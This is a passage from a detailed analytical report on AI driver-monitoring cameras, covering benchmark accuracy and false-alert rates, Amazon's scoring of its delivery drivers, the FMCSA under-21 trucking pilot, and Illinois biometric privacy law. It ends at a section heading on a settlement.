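Suppose a camera has a sensitivity of 95%, as Motive's did for phone calls, and a specificity of 99%, a figure invented here because VTTI did not measure it. If 1% of 10,000 short driving intervals include phone use, the camera gives 95 correct alerts and 99 false ones, a precision of about 49%.

If each interval lasts ten seconds, the intervals total 28 hours of driving, with three or four false alerts an hour. Camden and colleagues note that vendors let customers adjust alert thresholds because drivers complain about too many alerts.

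The result depends heavily on the rate of phone use. The last column below gives the result if a person reviews every clip, confirms 95% of the correct alerts and rejects 90% of the false ones.

| Intervals with phone use | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision | Precision after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5 | 100 | 9% | 47% |
| 1% | 95 | 99 | 49% | 90% |
| 5% | 475 | 95 | 83% | 98% |
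| 10% | 950 | 90 | 91% | 99% |

With the same camera, a driver who rarely uses a phone gets fewer alerts than one who often does, but only 9% of them are correct, compared with 91% for the frequent user. The share of correct alerts also falls as coaching succeeds. If a fleet cuts phone use from 1% of intervals to 0.1%, the correct alerts nearly disappear while the false ones continue at the same rate. The test-track results could not reveal this problem because the driver misbehaved in every trial.

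Human review helps a great deal, but only after the driver has heard the false alert. It also cannot recover phone use that the camera missed, and a reviewer who wrongly rejects 5% of correct alerts lowers overall sensitivity from 95% to about 90%. Without a reviewer, a camera would need about 99.9% specificity to reach 90% precision at a phone-use rate of 1%. Samsara's optional staff check does not cover phone-use events.

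Reviewers also need clear video. In VTTI's survey, 64% of drivers who rated Motive's night-time video agreed that it was good, compared with 46% for Lytx and 31% for Samsara. VTTI hid the brand names, but it did not get similar numbers of each company's customers, as it had wanted.

### Darkness, glasses and different faces

Lytx's camera alerted the driver to 73% of phone calls in daylight, but it gave no in-cab alert for phone use of any kind in about 70 trials at night or twilight. Samsara's rate for phone calls fell from 53% in daylight to 33% at night and 22% at twilight, and its rate for lap texting fell from 40% to zero. Motive's camera caught every call at night but only 40% of lap texting, down from 67% in daylight. The night trials took place under road lights, so they don't show how the cameras perform on an unlit road late at night.

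Research systems suggest that darkness need not be such an obstacle. Yang and colleagues describe one that lit the driver's face with infrared at night and estimated gaze with 92% accuracy. Another used a near-infrared camera and was about 93% accurate with 20 drivers, though only three of them wore glasses.

The evidence on glasses is thin. One system in the review was about 94% accurate with 20 drivers, nine of whom wore glasses. The team that reached only about 80% tested 13 people, using software that removed their glasses from the image before estimating gaze. Lighting and gaze categories also differed between the two studies, so glasses may not explain the gap. VTTI's driver wore glasses in every trial, so the benchmark cannot show whether glasses affected the results, and VTTI did not test sunglasses.

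There is even less evidence on skin tone and eye shape. VTTI's driver was white, and the comparison of gaze systems by Yang and colleagues covers cameras, data and accuracy but does not break down results by either trait. Both could plausibly matter. Darker skin may give less contrast in a dim image, and a drowsiness detector with one fixed cut-off for eye opening could mistake naturally narrow eyes for closing ones. A high average accuracy score would hide either problem if most of the people tested looked alike.

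### Nauto's test, and a fairer one

In December 2024 VTTI repeated much of its test with a camera from Nauto, another American vendor. Nauto commissioned the study, and this time its camera performed best. Fleet Maintenance's *Nauto edges AI dash cam competitors in VTTI benchmark study* (2025) reports that Nauto's camera detected phone calls, both kinds of texting and unfastened seat belts 100% of the time, day and night. It detected every rolling stop in daylight and 90% at night.

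These are good results, but they do not show that Nauto's camera is better than the others. VTTI tested it alone and compared its results with rivals' results from more than a year and a half earlier. It kept Nauto's camera in one position but had rotated the earlier cameras through three, and position had affected their results for texting. With ten trials in daylight and ten at night, even a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate as low as 83%. Nauto's chief executive said the technology could halve collisions, but the test did not measure collisions.

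Nauto's camera scored only 40% by day and 60% at night on close following. VTTI had set the device up incorrectly and rightly planned to repeat that part of the test. Motive, however, counted Samsara's disabled seat-belt alert as a zero in its headline average.

To make a public benchmark fair, vendors could pay into a common fund, and the testing institute could choose the behaviours to test and publish its plan in advance. Each vendor would inspect its own camera and confirm the settings before the first trial. The institute would then test every camera twice, once with the settings customers normally receive and once with thresholds matched across cameras as closely as possible. The first test would show how each camera performs for a fleet that keeps the default settings, and the second would come closer to comparing the detectors themselves.

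The test would also need many drivers with different skin tones and eye shapes, both with and without glasses and sunglasses. It should include unlit roads, and also rain, because VTTI tested only in dry weather. Researchers would report results for each group and treat the driver, not the trial, as the unit of analysis.

Most of the driving in the test should be ordinary, with drivers drinking coffee, scratching an ear, checking their mirrors and reaching for a wallet, so that researchers can count false alerts per hour as well as missed behaviours. This takes longer than staging phone calls, because a camera that gave no false alerts in 30 hours could still plausibly average one every ten hours. A serious test would need hundreds of hours. The institute should publish the result of every trial, with the software version, and repeat the test after major updates.

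## AI cameras in Amazon delivery vans

Amazon began installing AI cameras in its American delivery vans in early 2021. The drivers formally work for contractors, which Amazon calls delivery service partners and which typically have 15 to 40 drivers each. Vice's *Amazon’s AI Cameras Are Punishing Drivers for Mistakes They Didn’t Make* (2021) gives totals of 2,000 contractors and 115,000 drivers in the United States. Amazon chose the camera, wrote the consent form and decided how each alert would affect a contractor's score, so people who had no say in those decisions could lose money over a false alert.

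### What the cameras record

The Californian company Netradyne makes the camera, which is called Driveri. One lens faces the road, one faces the driver and two face the sides. The camera films whenever the ignition is on, and Amazon's consent form allows it to keep filming for up to 20 minutes after the ignition is turned off. It records no sound, and Amazon says nobody can watch a live feed.

Most footage stays on the device until new footage overwrites it. The Next Web (2021) reports that 16 signals lead to an upload. Four also produce an audio alert, nine upload silently, and three let the driver send footage, for example to show that someone else caused a crash. The camera gives a spoken warning for speeding or failing to stop but not for hard braking, according to TechSpot's *Amazon in-van surveillance under fire as videos appear on Reddit*. A driver may therefore learn about hard braking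 only when the weekly score arrives. The Drive's *Amazon Delivery Vans Will Soon Have Always-On Surveillance Cameras* reports that making a U-turn or blocking the lens also triggers an upload.

Amazon's *Camera Technology Notice* adds that the camera may upload footage to improve maps, and that Amazon or the contractor can request recordings still on the device. Amazon promises in the notice that neither will view the inside of the cab unless the driver started the recording, Amazon or its technology partners need to verify an alert, or the law otherwise permits it. These exceptions are wide. The second could cover any distraction or seat-belt alert, because the evidence for those alerts is inside the cab. Insurers, courts and opposing parties in a lawsuit can also obtain footage.

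The equipment has changed little since 2021. C. R. Calabria, a former driver, writes in Jacobin's *Amazon Is Perfecting Total Surveillance of Its Workforce* (2026) that most of Amazon's vehicles still have Driveri. In Britain, Amazon announced a two-lens version whose cabin camera switches off after the van has been stationary for 30 seconds.

### Consent as a condition of work

In March 2021 drivers had to accept a "biometric consent" form or lose their jobs, according to Vice's *Amazon Delivery Drivers Forced to Sign ‘Biometric Consent’ Form or Lose Job* (2021). A driver in Denver told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that the cameras were a privacy violation and "a breach of trust", and quit before the deadline.

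Drivers agree to Amazon's *Additional Acknowledgments and Authorizations for Background Check*. According to an undated copy of the form, Amazon may turn a driver's photograph into a facial scan to confirm identity, keep the scan for up to 30 days, and show the photograph to customers. The form covers background checks, identity verification and the van's cameras. Drivers accept all of it with one tap, so they cannot agree to the road-facing camera and decline the facial scan.

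S&P Global (2021) reported that legal experts thought state employment laws allowed this kind of monitoring. But signing the consent form is poor evidence that a driver was willing, because the form applies to anyone who delivers Amazon packages, and a driver who refuses can't avoid it by moving to another contractor. By comparison, an insurance customer who refuses monitoring pays the ordinary price, and families in the Ohio trial could decline without affecting the teenager's court case.

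In October 2025 Amazon announced its next device for drivers, smart glasses that show them where to take each package and photograph the delivery. Amazon describes the glasses as voluntary. *Amazon smart glasses will photograph homes, with no opt-out* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg column reporting that Amazon wants 5,000 drivers to wear them by the end of 2026 and more than 20,000 a year later. The glasses take a picture every few seconds while the driver is on foot, and an AI system uses the pictures to map neighbourhoods. The Amazon executive in charge said the intent "has never been stuff like surveillance". Whether the glasses remain voluntary will depend partly on how Amazon scores drivers. If the glasses make deliveries faster and Amazon raises its targets to match, drivers without them will find it harder to keep up.

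### From an alert to a lost bonus

Each week Amazon gave every driver a rating, from "fantastic" down to "poor", and combined the drivers' scores into a scorecard for the contractor. An internal document that Vice obtained in 2021 shows that safety and compliance made up 40% of the contractor's score. Three of the measures came with these limits:

| Measure | What counted as an event | Level for a "fantastic" score |
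|---|---|---|
| Following distance | A gap of 0.6 seconds or less | Typically 5 or fewer per 100 trips |
| Distraction | Looking down, looking at a phone or talking on one | Fewer than 5 per 100 trips |
| Signs and signals | Passing a stop sign without a full stop, an illegal U-turn or a red light (which counted as 10 events) | 50 or fewer per 100 trips |

Five distraction events per 100 trips is a very strict limit for an automated detector. If a trip is a ten-hour shift, the limit allows one event every 200 hours. A camera with one false distraction alert every 100 hours would put a contractor at twice the limit even if its drivers never looked away from the road.

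One contractor told Vice that Amazon paid an extra 15 cents per package for a "fantastic" score. At 20,000 packages a week, that bonus comes to $3,000. Another owner, in Washington state, said contractors needed the bonus to survive.

Contractors passed the pressure on to their drivers. In messages that a driver posted on Reddit, one owner complained of losing thousands of dollars over seat-belt violations and told drivers they would lose their incentive for any Netradyne event. This rule was much stricter than Amazon's, which allowed a few events per 100 trips, and it meant that a driver could lose the incentive over a single false alert.

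### The alerts that drivers disputed

Vice interviewed the Washington owner and six drivers in several states. Derek, a driver in Los Angeles, said he got an alert to keep a safe distance whenever another car cut in front of him. A former driver in Alabama said the camera classified a glance at the side mirror as distraction. A driver in Oklahoma complained mostly that the camera mistook yield signs for stop signs and sometimes reported a stop sign on a dirt road that had none.

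Vice's interviews do not give an error rate. Vice did not count the drivers' alerts or check a sample against the video, and drivers with complaints were probably more willing to talk. But drivers in different places reported similar problems, and the problems are plausible. For example, turning to a mirror changes the head pose that many distraction detectors rely on.

The complaints also describe different kinds of error. A stop-sign alert where there is no sign is a false alert. When another car cuts in, the gap may really be under 0.6 seconds (26 feet at 30 mph), so the measurement can be right even though the driver did nothing wrong. A minimum duration, like the 30 seconds in Samsara's default tailgating detector, would give a careful driver time to drop back. Amazon's definition, as quoted by Vice, has no minimum duration.

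Some drivers were penalised for stopping beyond a stop sign, where they could see past a bush or tree. Several responded by stopping twice, once at the sign for the camera and again farther on for the view. These penalties are easier to justify, because traffic law generally requires the first stop and the second is sensible at a blind junction. But stopping twice takes time, and a driver who must do it at dozens of junctions may try to make it up elsewhere.

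Contractors could dispute an event through an automated portal, and Amazon said its employees reviewed every appeal by hand so that errors would not count. Four drivers and the Washington owner said it was impossible to win an appeal in most circumstances. The owner found it pointless to review so many events when Amazon was unlikely to overturn them. One driver said Amazon did not respond when his company emailed to ask for the images behind flagged events.

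Drivers also had to rely on the contractor to appeal for them. A contractor gains financially from an appeal only if it changes the week's rating, so one driver's false alert may not be worth the staff time. The Oklahoma driver said his managers wouldn't bother without clear evidence, which is hard to supply without the video. Amazon does not appear to have published how many events contractors appeal and how many it reverses, which could settle much of the disagreement.

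In 2021 Amazon and the contractor could view uploaded clips through Netradyne's portal. In 2023 TechSpot cited a current driver who said that drivers had no access. Calabria writes that the system now also sends the video to the driver, which would make an unfair alert easier to challenge. This is one former driver's account, however, and the practice may not be universal. Amazon does not appear to have published its current thresholds or changed the basic appeals process.

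The 2023 article reported that footage from inside and around Amazon vans had leaked onto Reddit. It was unclear who had posted it or how they had obtained it. Whoever was responsible, this was a failure of data security, because Amazon had told drivers that only authorised people could see the recordings. Giving thousands of contractors access to a portal also creates thousands of places from which footage can leak.

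### What the 48% leaves out

Amazon answered the complaints with figures on safety. They have changed over time:

| Reported reduction | March 2021 | September 2021 | February 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents or collisions | 48% | 48% | "nearly 40%" |
| Driving without a seat belt | 60% | 60% | Not given |
| Stop-sign violations | 20% | 77%, including signals | Not given |
| Distracted driving | 45% | 75% | 89% |
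| Following too closely | Not given | 50% | Not given |
| Speeding | Not given | Not given | 83% |

HotHardware's *Amazon Forces Delivery Drivers To Agree To Constant Biometric Surveillance* printed a statement from Amazon saying that the March figures came from a pilot that covered more than two million miles between April and October 2020. By September, more than half the American fleet had cameras, and a spokesperson said the new figures covered everything since the pilot. Yet the reductions in accidents and unbelted driving were identical to the pilot's, while the reductions in distracted driving and stop-sign violations had grown by 30 and 57 percentage points. It seems more likely that Amazon reused two of the pilot's results than that a far larger fleet produced the same ones. Amazon later told British readers that the 48% came from "a successful deployment in the U.S."

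Amazon has not said how many accidents there were, what counted as one, or which vans or months it used for comparison. The number matters because two million miles is not much driving. If the vans had 40 accidents, including minor scrapes, in two million miles before the pilot and 21 in the same distance with cameras, the fall would be about 48%. Allowing only for chance, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 11% to 69%. If Amazon counted only serious crashes, there would be too few to draw a useful conclusion.

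The pilot also began in the first weeks of the pandemic, when traffic was unusually light. Emptier roads could explain part of the fall if Amazon compared the pilot with the previous year. The result would be much more convincing if the comparison was between vans with and without cameras over the same months.

The camera that measures distraction and following distance is also meant to change them. ExtremeTech's *AI Is Penalizing Amazon Delivery Drivers for Errors They Aren't Making* (2021) asks how Amazon measured these behaviours before it had the cameras. Amazon could have run the cameras silently at first, as the fleet researchers at Virginia Tech did, but it has not said that it did. Recorded events would also fall if Netradyne corrected false alerts or if drivers covered the lens.

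The 2024 figure, from a letter to Senator Chris Murphy (Amazon, 2024), covers a longer period than the pilot and is probably more representative. It is also smaller, even though the reported fall in distraction is larger. By then Amazon had more than 10,000 electric vans with automatic emergency braking, which should prevent some collisions with or without a camera and may account for some of the "nearly 40%" reduction.

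Outsiders cannot easily check whether the cameras prevent crashes. Most of the vans weigh less than 10,000 pounds and, according to an earlier letter from Senator Chris Murphy's office, some federal rules for commercial vehicles do not apply to them. Senators cited an estimate of 18.3 injuries per 100 contractor drivers in 2021, up 38% in a year, according to Urban Milwaukee. Amazon gave a rate of 8.9% for 2022, against an industry average of 9.8%. Both figures cover all injuries, including those from lifting packages, so they do not show the cameras' effect on crashes.

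The cameras may well have helped, because immediate alerts, weekly scores and financial incentives together are a stronger intervention than the warning lights that did little on their own in the NIOSH trial. But Amazon's figures do not show how large the benefit was. Amazon has enough vans that it could have measured this by introducing the cameras at randomly chosen depots first.

### Safe driving against the clock

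Contractors have to deliver packages on time and earn a good safety score. In June 2021 Vice reported that some were encouraging drivers to switch off Mentor, a phone app that scored their driving, so that they could meet Amazon's delivery quotas. Mentor's score was part of the contractor's safety rating, so these contractors were apparently trying to meet the quotas while hiding the effect on safety.

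Wearing a seat belt can conflict with keeping to a delivery schedule. Drivers told Vice that they might buckle and unbuckle dozens of times in a single neighbourhood. If this adds five seconds to each stop, a route with 180 stops takes 15 minutes longer. A driver who is behind schedule can recover that time by leaving the belt off, and will be tempted to if a late route seems more likely to cause trouble than the camera.

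Drivers also learned to avoid the camera. One in Kentucky said most of his colleagues covered it with stickers, under an informal policy of "don't ask, don't tell". *Amazon’s AI-Powered Cameras Punish Its Delivery Drivers* (Jackson, 2021) reports that others wore sunglasses so that the camera would not flag their eye movements as distraction. Truck drivers had blocked their cameras in the same way a decade earlier. False alerts give drivers more reason to do this, because they may expect a penalty for checking a mirror.

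Amazon disputes that its routes are too demanding. In its 2024 letter, it says that suggested routes include two 15-minute breaks and a 30-minute meal, and that more than 90% of drivers still finish before their planned shift ends. This is relevant evidence, but drivers could finish early by skipping breaks or speeding. Amazon has the data to check, since its app tracks each driver's pace and the camera records speed. It could report whether drivers with the heaviest routes have more safety events, and reduce those routes if they do.

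### Pay and monitoring at Amazon, UPS and FedEx

The best comparison of Amazon drivers' working conditions with those of their competitors comes from the Shift Project, a survey of American hourly workers. Schneider, Weil and colleagues (2025), in *Amazon Drives Low Wages*, used responses from 279 Amazon drivers, 1,659 at UPS and 1,359 at FedEx, collected between 2020 and 2024. The figures are approximate:

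| Drivers' reports | Amazon | UPS | FedEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average hourly pay | $19 | $35 | $25 |
| At least one cancelled shift in the past month | 30% | 15% | 15% |
| Paid sick leave | 40% | 70% | 70% |
| Employer uses technology "a great deal" to monitor quality of work | 75% | 60% | 55% |

Amazon drivers were also twice as likely as FedEx workers to report a leaderboard at work, or to get feedback on their speed from a device at least weekly (about 60% compared with 30%). Nearly half of the Amazon drivers had been in the job for less than a year, compared with 2% at UPS. High turnover makes coaching harder, because a supervisor may have only a few months to change a driver's habits.

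The survey had no questions about cameras, false alerts or safety scores, so its results can't be used to work out how much of this monitoring came from Netradyne. Some drivers answered before the cameras arrived. The Amazon group also included people who deliver in their own cars through Amazon Flex, its gig-work programme. Schneider and colleagues recruited respondents through Facebook and Instagram, and 279 is a small sample of such a large workforce. The gap in monitoring is less certain than the gap in pay, which is too wide for these problems to explain easily.

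UPS drivers also report a lot of monitoring, but UPS employs them directly and the Teamsters union negotiates their contract, most recently in 2023. Almost all of Amazon's contractors are non-union, so their drivers have no comparable way to bargain over a camera or a disputed score.

### Who employs the drivers

If Amazon were legally a joint employer, it could have to bargain with a drivers' union over matters it controls, which might include scoring and appeals. Amazon's position is that contractors hire and manage their own staff. In a June 2024 letter published by the Office of Senator Chris Murphy (2024), a group of senators from both parties argued that the AI cameras and compulsory consent forms were evidence of Amazon's control. The argument is strong because a company that decides how far a driver must stay from the car ahead, and ties money to compliance, is in some sense supervising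 that driver's work. But joint employment depends on the whole relationship, and no court or labour board has settled the question for Amazon's contractors.

The main case concerns Battle Tested Strategies, a contractor in Palmdale, California, whose drivers joined the Teamsters and whose contract Amazon ended in 2023. In August 2024, prosecutors at the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces union rights, found merit in the claim that Amazon was a joint employer. ABC News' *US labor regulator says Amazon is a joint employer* reported that they dismissed the charge that Amazon had ended the contract in retaliation. A second regional office soon reached a similar view about another contractor. These findings allowed prosecutors to bring a case but were not rulings against Amazon.

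In December 2025 a federal appeals court refused to halt the National Labor Relations Board's (NLRB) Palmdale proceedings, according to FreightWaves' *Amazon loses court fight over NLRB process involving DSPs*. But in April 2026 the NLRB moved to settle, which would avoid a potentially landmark decision on whether Amazon was the drivers' employer, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Labor Board Pushes to Settle Major Amazon Contractor Case* (2026). An administrative law judge approved the settlement in late May. The Teamsters (2026) called it a "sham" and sought permission to appeal, and the NLRB's docket still listed the case as open in July.

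The Teamsters have since concentrated on New York. Law360's *NYC In Spotlight Of Teamsters Latest Amazon Push* reports that experts see state-level campaigns as a possible way forward while the federal board is less favourable to unions. A driver who wants to challenge an alert still has to start with the contractor, which did not choose the camera and cannot change the score alone.

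## The dropped camera requirement for truck drivers under 21

Amazon required its contractors' drivers to accept a driver-facing camera. In July 2022 a federal regulator, the FMCSA, set the same requirement for truck drivers aged 18 to 20 who joined a new apprenticeship pilot. Congress overruled the agency 20 months later, after the trucking industry complained that extra requirements were keeping companies out. Few young drivers joined either before or after the change.

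Almost every American state lets 18-year-olds drive heavy trucks within its borders, but federal rules require drivers to be at least 21 to cross state lines. By that age, many potential recruits have settled into other careers (Lockridge, 2024, *Younger-Driver Pilot Program Drops 2 Controversial Requirements*). Land Line's *FMCSA to ease requirements in pilot program for under-21 drivers* reports that opponents of a lower age cite statistics that commercial drivers aged 19 and 20 are six times as likely as older ones to be in fatal crashes.

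### What the law required and what the regulator added

Congress ordered the pilot in Section 23022 of the *Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act*, which became law in November 2021. Apprentices needed a commercial licence to join, and then had to spend 400 hours on duty, including at least 240 driving, with an experienced driver in the passenger seat. During this probation the truck needed an automatic or automated transmission, automatic braking, a 65 mph limiter and a forward-facing camera that records events. Apprentices who finished could drive alone between states, and the law did not require any camera for that stage. The law allowed up to 3,000 apprentices at a time and ended the pilot after three years.

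The FMCSA's *Safe Driver Apprenticeship Pilot Program* (2022), the notice that set up the pilot, listed the same equipment and also required carriers (trucking companies) to register an apprenticeship programme with the Department of Labor. The agency's *Supporting Statement* (2022) defended registration as a way to protect young drivers from coercion and unfair pay, which could lead them to drive unsafely.

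The FMCSA added the driver-facing camera six months later, in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Renewal of an Approved Information Collection* (2022). Three safety groups had asked for the camera, although they opposed the pilot and wanted it ended. Samsara, which sells such cameras, had also asked for it. The FMCSA agreed that it needed both views "to be able to collect adequate safety data". It refused to extend the speed limiter and automatic braking requirements beyond probation because the cost might deter small carriers, but it did not discuss whether a second camera might also deter them.

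| Requirement | 2021 law | FMCSA, from July 2022 | FMCSA, from May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-facing camera | During probation | Throughout the apprenticeship | Still required |
| Driver-facing camera | None | Throughout the apprenticeship | Optional |
| Registration with the Department of Labor | None | Required | Optional |

The FMCSA had a reasonable case for wanting a second camera facing the driver, because a forward-facing camera cannot record a phone in the driver's hand and no experienced driver would be in the cab to notice it after probation. But Congress wanted to know whether apprentices were as safe as drivers of 21 and over. The FMCSA planned to use existing federal records of crashes and inspections instead of recruiting a control group, and those records do not include alerts from inside the cab. The camera could therefore show whether apprentices used their phones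 more once they drove alone, but the FMCSA could not have compared their phone use with that of older drivers.

The FMCSA limited what it collected. Carriers had to send a monthly list giving the driver, date, time and type of each event, and the researchers could ask for video if needed. Apprentices and their supervising drivers signed a consent form that an ethics board had to approve. These protections applied only to the study, and the employer kept the footage. An apprentice who refused the camera could not drive between states.

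The *Supporting Statement* also claims that the FMCSA had imposed no safety technology beyond what the law required, and it accepts the request for a driver-facing camera.

### How Congress removed the requirement

Only 113 carriers had applied to the pilot by February 2024, according to Land Line's *FMCSA reveals under-21 pilot program's underwhelming numbers*. The FMCSA had fully approved 34 and rejected 38 on safety grounds. Another 36 had met the safety standards but not completed registration. The American Trucking Associations (ATA), which represents trucking companies, blamed the low numbers on "extraneous" federal requirements. Members of a House subcommittee had pressed the head of the FMCSA about the pilot in December 2023.

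The ATA and a food distributors' association then pushed for a provision in the *Consolidated Appropriations Act*, which the president signed on 9 March 2024. It barred the FMCSA from spending money to make inward-facing cameras or registration a condition of joining.

The FMCSA dropped the driver-facing camera requirement on 14 May in its *Safe Driver Apprenticeship Pilot Program* (2024). Carriers could still choose to use driver-facing cameras, but they no longer had to report the alerts. All other requirements stayed the same, including the forward-facing camera. The notice traces the driver-facing camera requirement to the FMCSA's original announcement in January 2022, but that announcement mentions only a forward-facing camera.

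### Whether the camera kept carriers away

The camera requirement probably excluded some companies. Trucking Dive reports that unionised drivers at ABF Freight and TForce Freight negotiated bans on inward-facing cameras in their 2023 contracts. Those carriers could not have met the requirement without breaking the contracts. Such companies may never have applied, in which case they would not appear in the enrolment figures.

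The camera and registration requirements were both in place when applications opened, and they ended together, so nobody can separate their effects. But if together they had been the main obstacle, enrolment should have risen after they ended. The figures below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Safe Driver Apprenticeship Pilot Program* (2026), except for the monthly rates, which are calculated from them.

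| | Launch to end of 2023 | 2024 | January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier applications | 112 | 87 | 12 |
| Carriers approved | 34 | 25 | 3 |
| Carriers rejected on safety grounds | 38 | 43 | 7 |
| Apprentice applications | 36 | 32 | 12 |
| Apprentice applications per month | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Apprentices who withdrew voluntarily | 5 | 9 | 9 |

Carriers showed more interest in 2024, submitting 87 applications compared with 28 in the last nine months of 2023. Some of the 87 must have arrived before the rules changed in May, but the change may well have prompted others. It did not bring in more apprentices, who continued to apply at a rate of two or three a month.

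Dropping the registration requirement also seems to have done little for the 36 carriers that had only that step left. The FMCSA promised to contact them, but the Congressional Research Service counts all 36 among the carriers that later withdrew. The Service appears to have inferred this from running totals, so a few may have joined.

Other obstacles look more important. The FMCSA rejected 88 of the 211 carriers that applied for failing its safety standards. A carrier could qualify only if its crash rate and the rates at which inspectors ordered its drivers and its vehicles off the road were no higher than the national averages.

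Training an apprentice was also expensive. The FMCSA put the cost of employing a truck driver at about $32 an hour, so having an experienced driver in the passenger seat for 240 hours would cost about $7,700. The apprentice might then leave, or soon turn 21 and be free to drive for any carrier. Of the 76 apprentices the FMCSA approved, 20 had turned 21 by June 2025, six of them before finishing probation.

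Carriers also seem to have had trouble finding apprentices. They had 141 approved experienced drivers, almost two for every apprentice. One carrier, Pitt Ohio, asked the FMCSA to admit people who did not yet have a commercial licence, saying this would increase participation. The FMCSA refused in May 2024 because it could not judge the risk.

The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents self-employed truckers, said that low enrolment had "nothing to do with" cameras or registration, and blamed poor pay and working conditions. OOIDA opposes a lower driving age, so it had its own reasons for saying this. The figures cannot confirm its explanation, but they fit its view of the two requirements better than the ATA's.

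### An ending without a safety report

The pilot ended on 7 November 2025. FMCSA's *Safe Driver Apprenticeship Pilot Program Quarterly Program Update* (2025) gives the last published count, 23 active apprentices in June 2025, which was less than 1% of the number the law allowed. An FMCSA official told Trucking Dive that apprentices who had completed their training could keep driving between states until they turned 21.

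FMCSA was due to report to Congress on the pilot's safety by 7 March 2026 but had not published a report by September. It said in its *Waivers, Exemptions, and Pilot Programs Report to Congress* that it had seen "no adverse impacts" on safety in the 2023 and 2024 fiscal years. That statement covers all its waivers and exemptions as well as the pilot, which had so few apprentices that an adverse impact would have been hard to detect.

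The ATA is more confident, and in November 2025 it asked for a five-year exemption so that approved carriers could keep training drivers under 21. FMCSA's *Qualifications of Drivers* (2026) summarises the ATA's argument that the quarterly reports show millions of miles without reportable crashes. The last of those reports gives no mileage or crash figures. Even if apprentices had driven two million miles without a reportable crash, their true crash rate could plausibly be as high as 1.5 per million miles. At that rate, a driver covering 100,000 miles a year would have a reportable crash about every seven years.

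A good crash record among apprentices would also be hard to interpret, because the FMCSA admitted only carriers with average or better safety records and could remove risky drivers. Apprentices might therefore compare well with the national average even if their age made them more dangerous. The FMCSA can still compare each apprentice's record before and after probation, but it lost a consistent measure of distraction when carriers no longer had to report driver-facing alerts.

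Training and trucking associations support the request for an exemption, while safety groups and OOIDA oppose it. A House bill that cleared committee in May 2026 would also extend the pilot for former participants.

### What truckers dislike about driver-facing cameras

Truckers dislike driver-facing cameras, whatever effect the requirement had on enrolment. In a 2022 survey by ATRI, the trucking industry's research institute, the 650 drivers then using these cameras gave them an average approval of 2.24 on a scale from 0 to 10, according to Fuels Market News. Fleet News Daily's *ATRI Launches Survey to Gather Truck Driver Perspectives on Driver-Facing Cameras* (2022) notes that earlier ATRI research found drivers were very positive about road-facing cameras. They therefore object to being filmed themselves, not to having a camera in the truck.

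Transport Topics' *Inward-Facing Cameras Rate Low With Drivers* quotes ATRI attributing the low rating partly to drivers' limited experience with the cameras. This is not very convincing because the rating comes from drivers who already had one, though some may have had it only briefly. ATRI is also the research arm of the ATA, whose members buy the cameras. ATRI's other, more specific reasons are that drivers worried about privacy and the misuse of footage, and that many did not know how their company used the video, according to Wendt (2023), in *Research*.

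The fear of misuse has some basis. According to Heavy Duty Trucking, legal experts questioned by ATRI estimated that footage had cleared the driver in 49% of cases and proved negligence in 39%. These figures are lawyers' impressions rather than a count of cases, but they suggest that a driver cannot assume the video will help.

Karen Levy, a sociologist at Cornell University, spent years interviewing truckers for *Data Driven* (2022), a book mainly about electronic logs. Long-haul drivers eat and sleep in their cabs, often for weeks at a time, so a device in the cab is also in their home. Many took pride in organising their own work and knowing when they were too tired to drive. They found it degrading to have a machine override that judgement and to be treated as likely cheats.

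A camera records more than a log does, because it shows the driver's face and body as well as the truck's movements. The Amazon camera can film for 20 minutes after the engine stops, which may matter little to someone who goes home at night but would matter a great deal to a trucker about to undress and sleep behind the seats.

It is much less clear whether this dislike makes drivers quit or turn down jobs. ATRI's rating measures approval, and a driver who hates the camera may stay for the pay or the routes. In the pilot, voluntary withdrawals did not fall after the camera became optional, but this is weak evidence because the numbers are tiny and the FMCSA did not publish the apprentices' reasons for withdrawing or say whether their employers had kept the cameras.

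Some of the drivers' objections are to how companies use the cameras, which companies can change. ATRI recommends that, as far as possible, only safety managers see the footage. Its findings on confusion also suggest that a carrier should tell drivers in advance what triggers a recording, how long the company keeps it and whether it can lead to discipline. Levy's account adds a condition for sleeper cabs: the inward lens should be off and visibly covered whenever the driver is off duty. Drivers have more reason to trust such promises if the employer cannot withdraw them on its own. Drivers at ABF and TForce used their union contracts to keep the cameras out, but a contract could also allow cameras and set the terms of their use.

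## Illinois lawsuits over scanning truck drivers' faces

Truckers without a union contract have few legal grounds for objecting to a driver-facing camera. Illinois is the main exception. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get people's written consent before scanning their faces, and lets people sue companies that don't. Since 2021 drivers have used the Act against several camera makers and trucking companies. Lytx agreed to pay $4.25 million and Samsara $3.95 million, but no court appears to have decided, on full evidence, whether a camera that looks for distraction "scans" a face.

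### What the Act requires

Illinois passed the law after Pay By Touch went bankrupt. The company had stored thousands of shoppers' fingerprints so that they could use them to pay (Ferrero, 2025, *Identifiable to Whom?*). The worry was that people cannot replace a fingerprint or a face if someone steals the data.

The Act covers "biometric identifiers", which include fingerprints, voiceprints and any "scan of hand or face geometry". It also covers "biometric information", meaning information that is based on an identifier and used to identify someone. A company that collects either must:

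- publish a policy on how long it keeps the data, and destroy the data once it has served its purpose or within three years of the company's last contact with the person, whichever comes first;
- tell the person in writing that it is collecting the data, why, and for how long;
- obtain a written release from the person before it starts.

The company also may not sell the data or otherwise profit from it. A person can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or for their actual losses if those are larger. The fixed sums matter because few drivers could prove that a face scan cost them money.

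In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held that a new claim arose with every scan. The defendant, the restaurant chain White Castle, said it could owe its workers more than $17 billion. The legislature responded in August 2024 with an amendment that limits each person to one recovery when a company repeatedly collects the same data by the same method. The amendment also allows electronic signatures.

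In *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026), Judge Michael Brennan ruled for a federal appeals court that the limit applies to cases already pending. One plaintiff, a truck driver who said the railway had scanned his fingerprints about 1,500 times, could have recovered $7.5 million without the limit but can now recover at most $5,000. The limit matters at least as much for cameras, which may analyse a face throughout a shift. Even if a court had counted only one scan per shift, each driver could have recovered $1 million for 1,000 shifts at the lower rate.

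### From Lewis's complaint to a settlement

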